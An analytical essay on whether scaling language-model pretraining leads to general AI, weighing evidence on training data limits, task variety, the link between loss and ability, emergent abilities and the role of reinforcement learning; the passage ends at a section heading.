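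A paraphrase can make a fact easier to learn, but the fact still has to come from the original page. Synthetic text helps most where a computer can check it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that it had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. The theoretical worry is "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose diversity with each generation. Kang and colleagues found signs of this with synthetic textbooks but not with paraphrases, though they tested only one generation.

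Code, images and video are other sources of training data. According to Mohri and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code eased a shortage of text. Epoch AI counts a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, so about 2.8 billion hours of video would match the stock of text. It is unclear how much a language model would learn from that video. Villalobos and colleagues left other media out of their main estimate partly because some kinds, such as astronomical data, had not yet proved useful for training language models.

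### From variety to generality

More data could also help by being more varied. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive argues that breadth of training data made language models general. He recalls that GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text, and getting better at predicting it didn't carry over well to other tasks. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and, by his account, began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression, although it had "never seen that exact thing before". Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as developers add more kinds of tasks.

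But GPT-2 was also a bigger model trained on more text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. Controlled studies can, and the ones most favourable to variety concern models that learn from tables. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) kept the data the same and changed only the number of tasks the model practised, where a task means predicting one column of a table from others. With five tasks, the model did barely better than guessing on new datasets, but with tens of thousands it did well. Variety produced this gain without extra data, although every task had the same form.

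More varied pretraining also helped robots in *RoboCasa365* (2026), a study in simulated kitchens. Pretraining on 300 tasks gave better results on later tasks than pretraining on 50, especially when the robot had few examples of the later task. For language models, *Meta-rater* (2025) found that restricting pretraining to Common Crawl lowered performance in all three test categories, most of all in commonsense reasoning.

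But Patel and Han found that training on the Pile, a dataset with 22 kinds of source including patents, medical papers and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the much narrower OpenWebText. They suggest that a model gains little from patents when it is tested on general questions in ordinary English. This is what one would expect if training mostly helps with tasks that resemble the training data.

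### Or only wider coverage

On this less flattering reading, a wider dataset makes a model look more general because more of the test tasks resemble something in the training data. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay on collecting training data, attributes much of the visible progress of the preceding year to carefully targeted text and practice tasks, and says that OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity are no accident. Patel raised a related objection with Amodei, asking why companies build practice environments for particular office programs if models are learning to learn. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei answered that the company wants its models to generalize from many practice tasks, as they did in pretraining, and is not trying to teach them every possible skill.

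Many experiments can't settle whether more varied data makes a model more general, because a broader training mix usually includes the skills on the test. *Vero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to models that answer questions about images, compared training on one category of task with training on a mixture of six, using 100,000 examples in each case. Training on one category often left performance on the others unchanged or made it worse, and the mixture avoided these losses. But the mixture contained all six categories, so models trained on it were tested only on categories they had already practiced. The few cases where training on one category improved another are better evidence of generality. For one model, training on spatial tasks raised scores on science and mathematics by 6.6 points.

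A better experiment removes everything closely related to the target task from the training data, then keeps adding unrelated tasks. If variety produces generality, the model should need fewer and fewer examples to learn the target. If only coverage matters, the number of examples it needs should change little until a closely related task is added.

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, always for the same number of steps. They then gave each model 20 examples of a new task, which was to find the number just before a given one. The set of eight tasks included the reverse task, finding the number just after.

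| Pretraining | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including the mirror image | 72% |
| The same set without the mirror image | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including the mirror image | 21% |
| The same 16 tasks, trained twice as long | 36% |

One related task accounts for most of the success, and adding eight more tasks made the result worse, partly because each task then got less training. The eight-task models learned other new tasks poorly, scoring 8 percent on modular addition and zero on sorting. The 17 percent success that remained without the mirror-image task might be a real benefit of variety, but results varied widely across the three runs.

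Training on more varied tasks did seem to leave the models with more information about unfamiliar number properties, though they could rarely use it after 20 examples. Meng and colleagues tested how well a simple formula could read this information from inside the models, using properties they had never trained on. The share of variation it explained rose from 20 percent with one training task to 37 percent with 16.

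The evidence so far favours coverage as the explanation for what small models can do on new tasks, but sixteen tasks is very few. The table models also did little better than chance with five tasks, and became good only at some point between five and tens of thousands. A frontier model's training data contains far more tasks than that. Only its developer could run the same experiment at full scale, by leaving a whole field such as organic chemistry out of pretraining and measuring how quickly the finished model learns it.

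The answer affects how much data premise 2 requires. If variety produces generality, developers need only a broad sample of human tasks, and the model can generalize to the rest. If variety only widens coverage, they need data close to every kind of work they want done, including work that people have rarely written down. Coverage could still be enough for AGI defined as doing most economically valuable work, but each new occupation would need its own data.

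## Does better prediction bring broader ability?

Some words are hard to predict without working something out, like the arrival time in the train example. Suppose a model is given another such sentence that it has not seen before: "In a race between four friends, Priya finished ahead of Tom, Tom finished ahead of Lena, and Omar finished ahead of Priya, so the winner was". The model can predict from common phrases alone that a name comes next, and the sentence contains four. If it gives each name a probability of one quarter, its error on that word is ln 4, or 1.39. A model that puts the runners in order can give Omar a probability of 95 percent, for an error of 0.05. Training therefore favours ordering the runners over guessing. It also favours other knowledge that helps predict text, such as the result of a chemical reaction or the output of a computer program. This is the main reason to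 believe premise 3, that lower loss brings broader ability.

The model need not solve the problem as a person would. It could pick the one name that never follows the words "ahead of", which also gives Omar. That trick fails when a text says that Tom finished "behind" Priya. A large and varied dataset contains many such phrasings, so a narrow trick repeatedly leads to errors that a general method would avoid. But training is not guaranteed to produce the general method rather than a big collection of tricks.

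The argument also gives no timetable. Getting Omar right lowers the average loss of a 1,000-token document by only about 0.0013, and a model could gain as much by predicting commas a little better. If the loss falls by 0.01, the model may have improved slightly at every token, or it may have learned to solve a puzzle like this one at one token in 130. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put the difficulty in a formula:

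p(answer | question) = exp(−ℓ(answer | question))

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the answer to one particular question, and it determines the probability that the model gives that answer. Because pretraining loss is an average, two models can have the same pretraining loss but different values of ℓ. If the training data contains nothing like the question, ℓ may also depend on other factors, such as the model's size.

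### The abilities that OpenAI matched to its losses

In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki paired the losses of its models with the abilities that appeared in them.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain of thought |
| below 0.8 | Strong results in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | New results on open mathematical problems |
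| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further "transformative" abilities, not named |

Pachocki made all but the last of these pairings after the abilities had appeared, and he says himself that it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at these losses. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, says that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Anyone can draw up such a list in hindsight, because every ability has some loss at which people first noticed it.

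The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 was stated in advance, but it specifies no abilities, so almost any impressive result would count as a success. Pachocki adds that OpenAI may not be testing for the new abilities today. A stricter forecast would specify tasks that current models fail and the loss at which a future model should pass them.

His best evidence is from mathematics. OpenAI had already been testing its models on open problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the model at 0.76 and the groundbreaking results began. However, the essay doesn't say how many problems there were or what share each model solved, and a new model usually differs from the old one in more than its loss. Mowshowitz believes the account but doubts that it shows cause, since everything about these models improves over time. Falling loss will correlate with almost anything that rose during the same years.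 Even that correlation can fail when later training differs. According to IT之家, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored well below it on Anthropic's capability index.

"Cause" is also an odd word here, because nobody can lower a model's loss directly. Developers change the model, the data or the length of training, and both the loss and the abilities change as a result. A more useful question is whether we can work out what a model can do from its loss alone, however the developer achieved that loss.

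### Comparing models with the same loss

Du and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and network design. At regular points during training, they ran each model on 12 tests, ranging from trivia to mathematical word problems, and plotted the scores against the loss. The points for all three sizes fell on the same curves, so a small model late in its training got about the same scores as a large model early in its training when their losses were equal. Another 28 models, the smallest with 300 million parameters, fitted the pattern.

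This supports premise 3 much better than OpenAI's list does, because the passage of time can't explain it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that extended the result. In that study, models with the same loss had the same abilities even when they differed in network design or tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same.

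AI companies don't meet that condition, since they change their data from one model to the next. When the data differ, ranking models by loss can put them in the wrong order. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on C4, a set of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another public dataset, using scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models did so when it was measured on computer code. OpenAI also measures loss on code, so comparing its models from different years could mislead in the same way. The controlled result therefore supports premise 3 most strongly for models trained on the same data, and less strongly for the sequence from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026.

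### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. Asking a model to reason in steps helped only if it had been trained with around 10^23 FLOP or more.

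In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using roughly eight times GPT-3's compute.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability p^20.

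| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 of 20 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 of 20 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 of 20 | 36% |

Accuracy per step and the partial-credit score both rise smoothly, the latter from 16 to 19, while the all-or-nothing score grows thirtyfold. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 1.2 percent will score zero on 50 problems more than half the time. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues applied the idea to addition. When they gave credit for each correct digit, the ability appeared gradually instead of suddenly.

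Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that scored about as well as guessing. But they called the scoring "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer without mistakes.

Du and colleagues' results support them. On eight of their 12 tests, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, made up of school and professional exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. (They measured loss on their own data, so this figure can't be compared with OpenAI's.) For the exam questions, they then replaced the right-or-wrong score with the probability the model gave to the right option, which can rise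 gradually, but the curve still bent at about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, a measure of error (lower is better) that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, and it did improve before the loss fell to 2.2. They are right to discount this, because the score can improve without the model knowing any more answers. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75.

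In at least one case, the threshold must be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Scoring with partial credit would not remove this limit. The task is artificial, so the result only makes it plausible that some jumps on ordinary tests have a similar cause.

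*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing score but rises gradually on a finer one. For many purposes the answer doesn't matter, because only complete success counts. One false step invalidates a proof, and an intruder who gets past 19 of 20 defences still hasn't got in. People often care about the all-or-nothing score in mathematics and cybersecurity, where Pachocki reports the most dramatic recent gains. The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found can give warning of a jump in that score only if someone measures the individual steps beforehand.

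### Predicting test scores from the loss

Researchers have tried to forecast ability from loss. They usually measure the loss and test scores of small or partly trained models, fit a curve and extend it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises a common version of this method, which fits an S-shaped curve rising from chance-level scores to a ceiling. That version assumes that average loss is enough to predict the score on every test, and that every test follows the same shape of curve. The paper instead trains a neural network to forecast test scores from the loss on each token and the model's past scores.

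Simple curves often fit task scores badly. In a 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On each of the other 28, scores jumped, fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

The 39 percent depends partly on which models are studied and how they are tested. On the BoolQ test, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too close together, while a group with a wider range of losses showed a clearer one. CommonsenseQA gave a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

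The problem also occurs outside ordinary text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports on chemistry models with up to about 200 million parameters. Their loss fell steadily as the models and the data grew, but in some settings the loss did not predict how well they would do on later tasks.

None of this contradicts the finding that models with equal losses have equal abilities. If two models have the same loss and one can write a working program, the other probably can too. But we can't use this finding to predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached. Lourie and colleagues rely on this link between loss and ability in their 2026 paper, and grant that abilities are often impossible to predict.

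They also warn that extending a curve makes small errors grow, and that multi-step tasks make this worse. If a task has n steps and the model's loss on each is ℓ, the model succeeds with probability exp(−nℓ). If a forecast of ℓ is too high by 0.02, the true success rate will be about one and a half times the forecast on a task of 20 steps, and more than seven times the forecast on a task of 100 steps. An error that would barely show on a chart of losses can therefore be the difference between a model that almost never finishes a long task and one that often does.

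### What this means for forecasts

Developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS notes. This can happen even when the loss is exactly what they planned. The effects of scaling can be abrupt while the method stays the same and the loss falls steadily, so someone who expects continued pretraining to lead to AGI has no reason to expect it to arrive gradually.

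A score of zero is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model that fails every 20-step problem on a short test might get 80 percent of the steps right or only 10 percent. A modest improvement would produce visible success in the first case, but the second would need a much larger one. GPT-3's failure at Word in Context looked like a flaw in the method, but it was overcome by scaling up further. Testers can't assume that every zero is about to rise, though, because scores on some tasks fall as models get better at prediction. They can narrow down the possibilities by grading each step separately, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

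Pachocki extrapolates from the sudden change in mathematics to AI research. He thinks AI systems could conceivably produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He concedes that this research relies more on experiments, which take time and chips, but points out that people have missed simple ideas in the field for years. What happened in mathematics is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it can't be used to predict the date, because OpenAI recognised which loss mattered for mathematics only after a model had reached it. The corresponding loss for AI research could be 0.70 or 0.60, or lower than any model can reach on this test.

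## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

According to premise 4, later training mostly draws out what pretraining created. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into RL, and their models now write far longer chains of thought before they answer. The models' abilities rose a great deal, and OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved for more than a year. Anyone defending premise 4 has to show that the base models already had those abilities in some meaningful sense.

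### Learning from tasks that a program can check

Suppose the task is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360. The right answer is 24. In a version of RL that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of attempts at the problem, say 16. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A program then gives each attempt one point if its final number is 24 and none otherwise.

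If four of 16 attempts match the correct answer, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training procedure makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failures less probable, in proportion to these differences. It repeats this over many thousands of problems, with the improved model making the new attempts.

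Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can find methods that no person showed it. But the program scores only the final number, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument, and training also reinforces any pointless steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones.

If all 16 attempts fail, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in about 28 percent of such groups. If the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 60,000 will include a success. RL can therefore only reinforce what the model already does occasionally, which is a good reason to believe premise 4.

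But the chances change during training. A model that gets better at short equations will start to solve a few longer ones, and the next round of training can reinforce those successes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, starting from random moves with no pretraining on human games. So RL can create abilities in principle, and the dispute is over how much it does so in language models.

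The gains from RL also depend on which tasks have a reliable check. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that RL in language models had finally worked. He thought the evidence was conclusive only in mathematics and competitive programming, and that models had yet to demonstrate success on long-running work. A program can check a number or run a piece of code in seconds, but it can't easily check whether a business plan is good.

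### How longer reasoning uses more compute

A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, about two operations per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a ten-token answer takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes about a thousand times as many operations.

The calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results and using them in later steps. A longer output also lets it abandon an approach that isn't working and try another.

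A base model may waste a longer chain of reasoning by repeating itself or building on an early mistake. RL makes long chains more useful, because attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, and training then reinforces the checking. RL therefore improves the reasoning at a given length and also lets the model benefit from reasoning for longer.

Toby Ord tried to separate these two effects in his essay on the inefficiency of RL. He found that the first step from a base model to a reasoning model improved performance somewhat when the length of the reasoning was held fixed, but that letting the model reason about 30 times longer improved it much more. By his rough estimate, the RL added only about 1 percent to the cost of training, while the longer reasoning multiplies the cost of every answer by about 30.

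### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Pachocki calls what follows pretraining "targeted elicitation". He says GPT-4 was already good at using a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to train for it and produce its reasoning models.

Pachocki accepts that the loss misses the gains from chain of thought, but Kaplan emphasizes this weakness much more. IT之家 reports that he opposes relying on a loss limit partly because he thinks large-scale RL can raise ability substantially while the loss stays the same. To show this, he compared the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Readers can check his comparison against the public ECI scores in Epoch AI's table.

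| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI, from Kaplan | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on version |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | about 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | about 140 | 141.6 |

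The two indexes show the same pattern. They differ most on o3, whose AECI score is just above the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Comparisons of loss are meaningful only within one company.

The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by about 20 points, slightly more or less depending on the index, while the loss fell by 0.002. At about the same time, more pretraining produced GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and whose score was 7 to 10 points higher. o1 improved on GPT-4o's score by more than that, with no reduction in loss.

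Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 31 percent when it was first released, GPT-4o 49 percent and GPT-4.5 69 percent. Yet Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said that o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems.

OpenAI's later models follow the same pattern. GPT-5.2 scores 152 on the public index, more than 20 points above GPT-4o, with about the same loss. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss chart that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning.

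These comparisons do not separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning. For instance, Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting that allows it about 64,000 tokens of thinking. The comparisons also can't rule out the effect of other changes in training, especially since Pachocki says algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between the phases.

Kaplan's full set of numbers, like the Sonnet scores alone, is consistent both with RL eliciting abilities the base model already had and with RL creating new ones. Choosing between these explanations requires experiments that compare a base model directly with its RL-trained version.

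### What the experiments found

The experiment most favourable to premise 4 compares base models with RL-trained ones as both get more attempts at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many.

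The arithmetic makes this less surprising. If a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is

1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 0.92

Suppose there are 100 such problems. The base model solves about two of them with one attempt at each, and about 92 with 128 attempts at each. If RL raises the success rate to 60 percent on 80 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 20, the trained model solves about 48 with one attempt at each, but it can never solve more than 80, however many attempts it gets.

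Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already do the reasoning seen in their RL-trained versions. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could add new reasoning patterns. Distillation also comes after pretraining, so even this study doesn't show that all later training only draws out abilities the base model already has.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of elicitation. The researchers trained a Qwen model specialized for mathematics with random rewards, which contain no information about how to solve problems. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Most of that improvement can't have come from learning which answers were right. But random rewards did little for models from other families, so the result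 may depend on something specific to Qwen's pretraining.

A different objection is that pass@k can give credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 12 percent chance of producing the right one in 128 attempts and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if another model judged the reasoning to be correct too. On that stricter score, the RL-trained model kept its lead even with many attempts. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the judging model recognised bad reasoning.

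Yue and colleagues' models may have had too little RL. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with RL for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The range of problems it could solve at all grew most where the starting model had been weakest.

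This is good but not conclusive evidence that longer and more varied RL does more than sharpen existing skills. The starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of a larger model, so the comparison is not with a true base model. And even 256 failures in a row don't prove that success was impossible, because they are compatible with a success rate of about 1 percent.

The cleanest evidence that RL can create new abilities comes from an artificial task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first taught a model made-up rules for transforming strings of letters, then used RL to reward it for applying two rules in succession. The model learned to combine rules in ways it had not practised, including longer combinations than any in its RL training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability.

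No prompt for just one of the rules could have elicited that skill, but the model needed to know the rules before RL could teach it to combine them. Together, the experiments suggest that RL on a narrow set of short problems mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and that RL can also build new abilities from old ones when the tasks require it.

### When an ability counts as already there

A language model assigns a nonzero probability to nearly every possible sequence of tokens. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write a proof of any provable statement. If "already there" only means that the probability is above zero, premise 4 is true of every model, including one with random parameters. The premise is interesting only if it limits the number of attempts.

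If a base model solves a mathematical problem in 2 percent of attempts, making 128 attempts is practical. If a program can check the answers, someone with only the base model could already get the solution, and it seems fair to call the ability latent. Without such a check, the user has 128 candidate answers and no way to tell which are right. RL moves the checking into training, so the user doesn't have to do it.

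Success on long tasks is much harder to describe as elicitation. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The model would complete the job about once in five billion attempts. Every step is well within its ability, but nobody could get the finished job by trying repeatedly. Many jobs don't allow repeated attempts anyway. For example, an agent can't send the same customer 128 versions of an email and keep the best.

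Now suppose that RL teaches the model to notice and repair nine of every ten mistakes. It then fails at only 2 percent of steps and finishes the job 13 percent of the time, whereas before RL it almost never finished. That matters to the employer, who wants the finished job, even though Pachocki could rightly say that the base model already knew how to do the steps, and perhaps how to spot an error.

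For forecasting, the sensible test is whether people could have obtained the result from the base model at an affordable cost. By that test, premise 4 holds up well on short problems with checkable answers and poorly on long ones. Defining AGI as doing most economically valuable work includes many long jobs, so premise 4 is weakest on the tasks most important to the argument.

Pretraining still matters a good deal. A base model that gets only 20 percent of the steps right needs much more improvement, and it may never produce the first successes for RL to reinforce. This suggests a weaker premise, that RL needs a strong base model and achieves more with a stronger one.

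### What more reinforcement learning buys

If RL does create abilities, how far it can go depends partly on its cost. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how success rates rise with RL compute. Its authors fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the rate before it. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 20 percent for R₀, 60 percent for A, 1 for B and 1,000 GPU-hours for C_mid, the success rate is 40 percent after 1,000 hours, 56 percent after 10,000 and just under 60 percent after 100,000.

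Khatri and colleagues found that many details of the method changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling without moving the ceiling much. They could predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part. Longer reasoning and a larger model each raised the ceiling, which supports the weaker version of premise 4. But each curve describes one model trained on one set of problems. Adding new kinds of tasks starts a new curve, so the formula doesn't give a ceiling for RL in general.

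Ord compared RL with letting a model think for longer. On a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score on the AIME from about 20 to 80 percent. Increasing RL compute by the same factor raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

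Part of the explanation is that a model learns little from each attempt in RL. A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and the model may write thousands of tokens before receiving it. In pretraining, every token provides a correction. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Ord also estimates that a millionfold increase in RL would be needed to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that a hundredfold increase in training improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in reasoning, a figure that comes partly from Andy Jones's 2021 study of programs that play the board game Hex. Ord then doubles the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, to convert the increase in reasoning into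 an equivalent increase in RL.

Public ECI scores provide a rough check on Ord's estimate. By his figures, OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and probably ten times more again for GPT-5. The score rose 4.5 points from o1 to o3 and 3.2 points from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times its predecessor's pretraining compute, scored 7 to 9 points above GPT-4o. One tenfold increase in pretraining compute raised the score about as much as two or three tenfold increases in RL compute, close to the three that Ord's estimate implies. Each score is uncertain by several points, and the models differ in other ways, so the agreement could be partly luck.

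Scaling up RL was nevertheless cheap at first, because companies had spent so little on it. Raising RL spending from 1 percent of the cost of pretraining to 10 percent adds only 9 percent to the total training cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies that total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected the other leading companies to do the same soon, after perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from cheap RL.

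His conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence was too pessimistic in one respect, because he assumed that pretraining had stalled. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. Developers can also train a model on successful chains of thought from an earlier one, so that it needs fewer tokens to reach the same answers. Some of the compute that longer reasoning would use on every query is then used once, in training. Neither development makes RL itself scale any better.

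### The acceleration since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. This length, called the time horizon, began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index, so reasoning models can't explain the first part of the rise. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already scored 132 in May, about five points above the best model of early April, though its score is very uncertain. However, o1 reached 142 in December. Fitting two joined lines to data with a sudden jump can make the change appear earlier than it was, because the lines can't represent a jump.

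In April 2026, Epoch AI tested several explanations on four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked their predictions against the following six months, then added more data and repeated the test. Across three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

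This suggests that progress did speed up in 2024, but it doesn't show why, because heavier RL, longer chains of thought and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact rate of growth. The three measures also depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and have concentrated their RL, so progress may not have sped up as much in work that is hard to check. The fourth measure, the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

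### Which kind of continuity remains

Only the first stage of training, pretraining, still uses the same method as earlier models. Someone can define "the same procedure" broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but continuing that procedure then means more than extending pretraining.

Whether the trend has continued depends on the measure, since loss and ability have not followed the same curve. On most of Epoch AI's measures, extrapolating the ability trend from 2023 would have underestimated later progress. A steady trend that includes the reasoning models may still be useful for forecasting, but it reflects the combined effects of pretraining, RL and longer answers.

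The looser claim that scaling up pretraining is sufficient for AGI, which allows for later training, is defensible only if "elicitation" includes teaching a model to finish long jobs that it could almost never finish before. It is more accurate to say that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the first rare successes, and that RL makes some of those successes common and builds further abilities on them.

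OpenAI could test that account by applying the same RL, with the same tasks and the same limit on reasoning, to base models with losses of 0.90, 0.82 and 0.76. If the account is right, the gains on long tasks should be much larger at the lower losses. If the gains turned out about equal, RL would depend less on pretraining than even the weaker premise assumes, and a forecast based on loss would be of little use for the work that matters most to AGI.

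## Abilities that critics say the recipe lacks

Premise 5 is that pretraining and later training can supply everything general intelligence needs. Critics most often name four missing abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples, continuing to learn after release, and modelling the physical world. To refute the premise, they need a reason to think that more of the same training won't help, not just evidence that today's models lack one of these abilities. GPT-3, for example, couldn't compare word meanings, but a larger model of the same general kind could.

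### Solving unfamiliar problems

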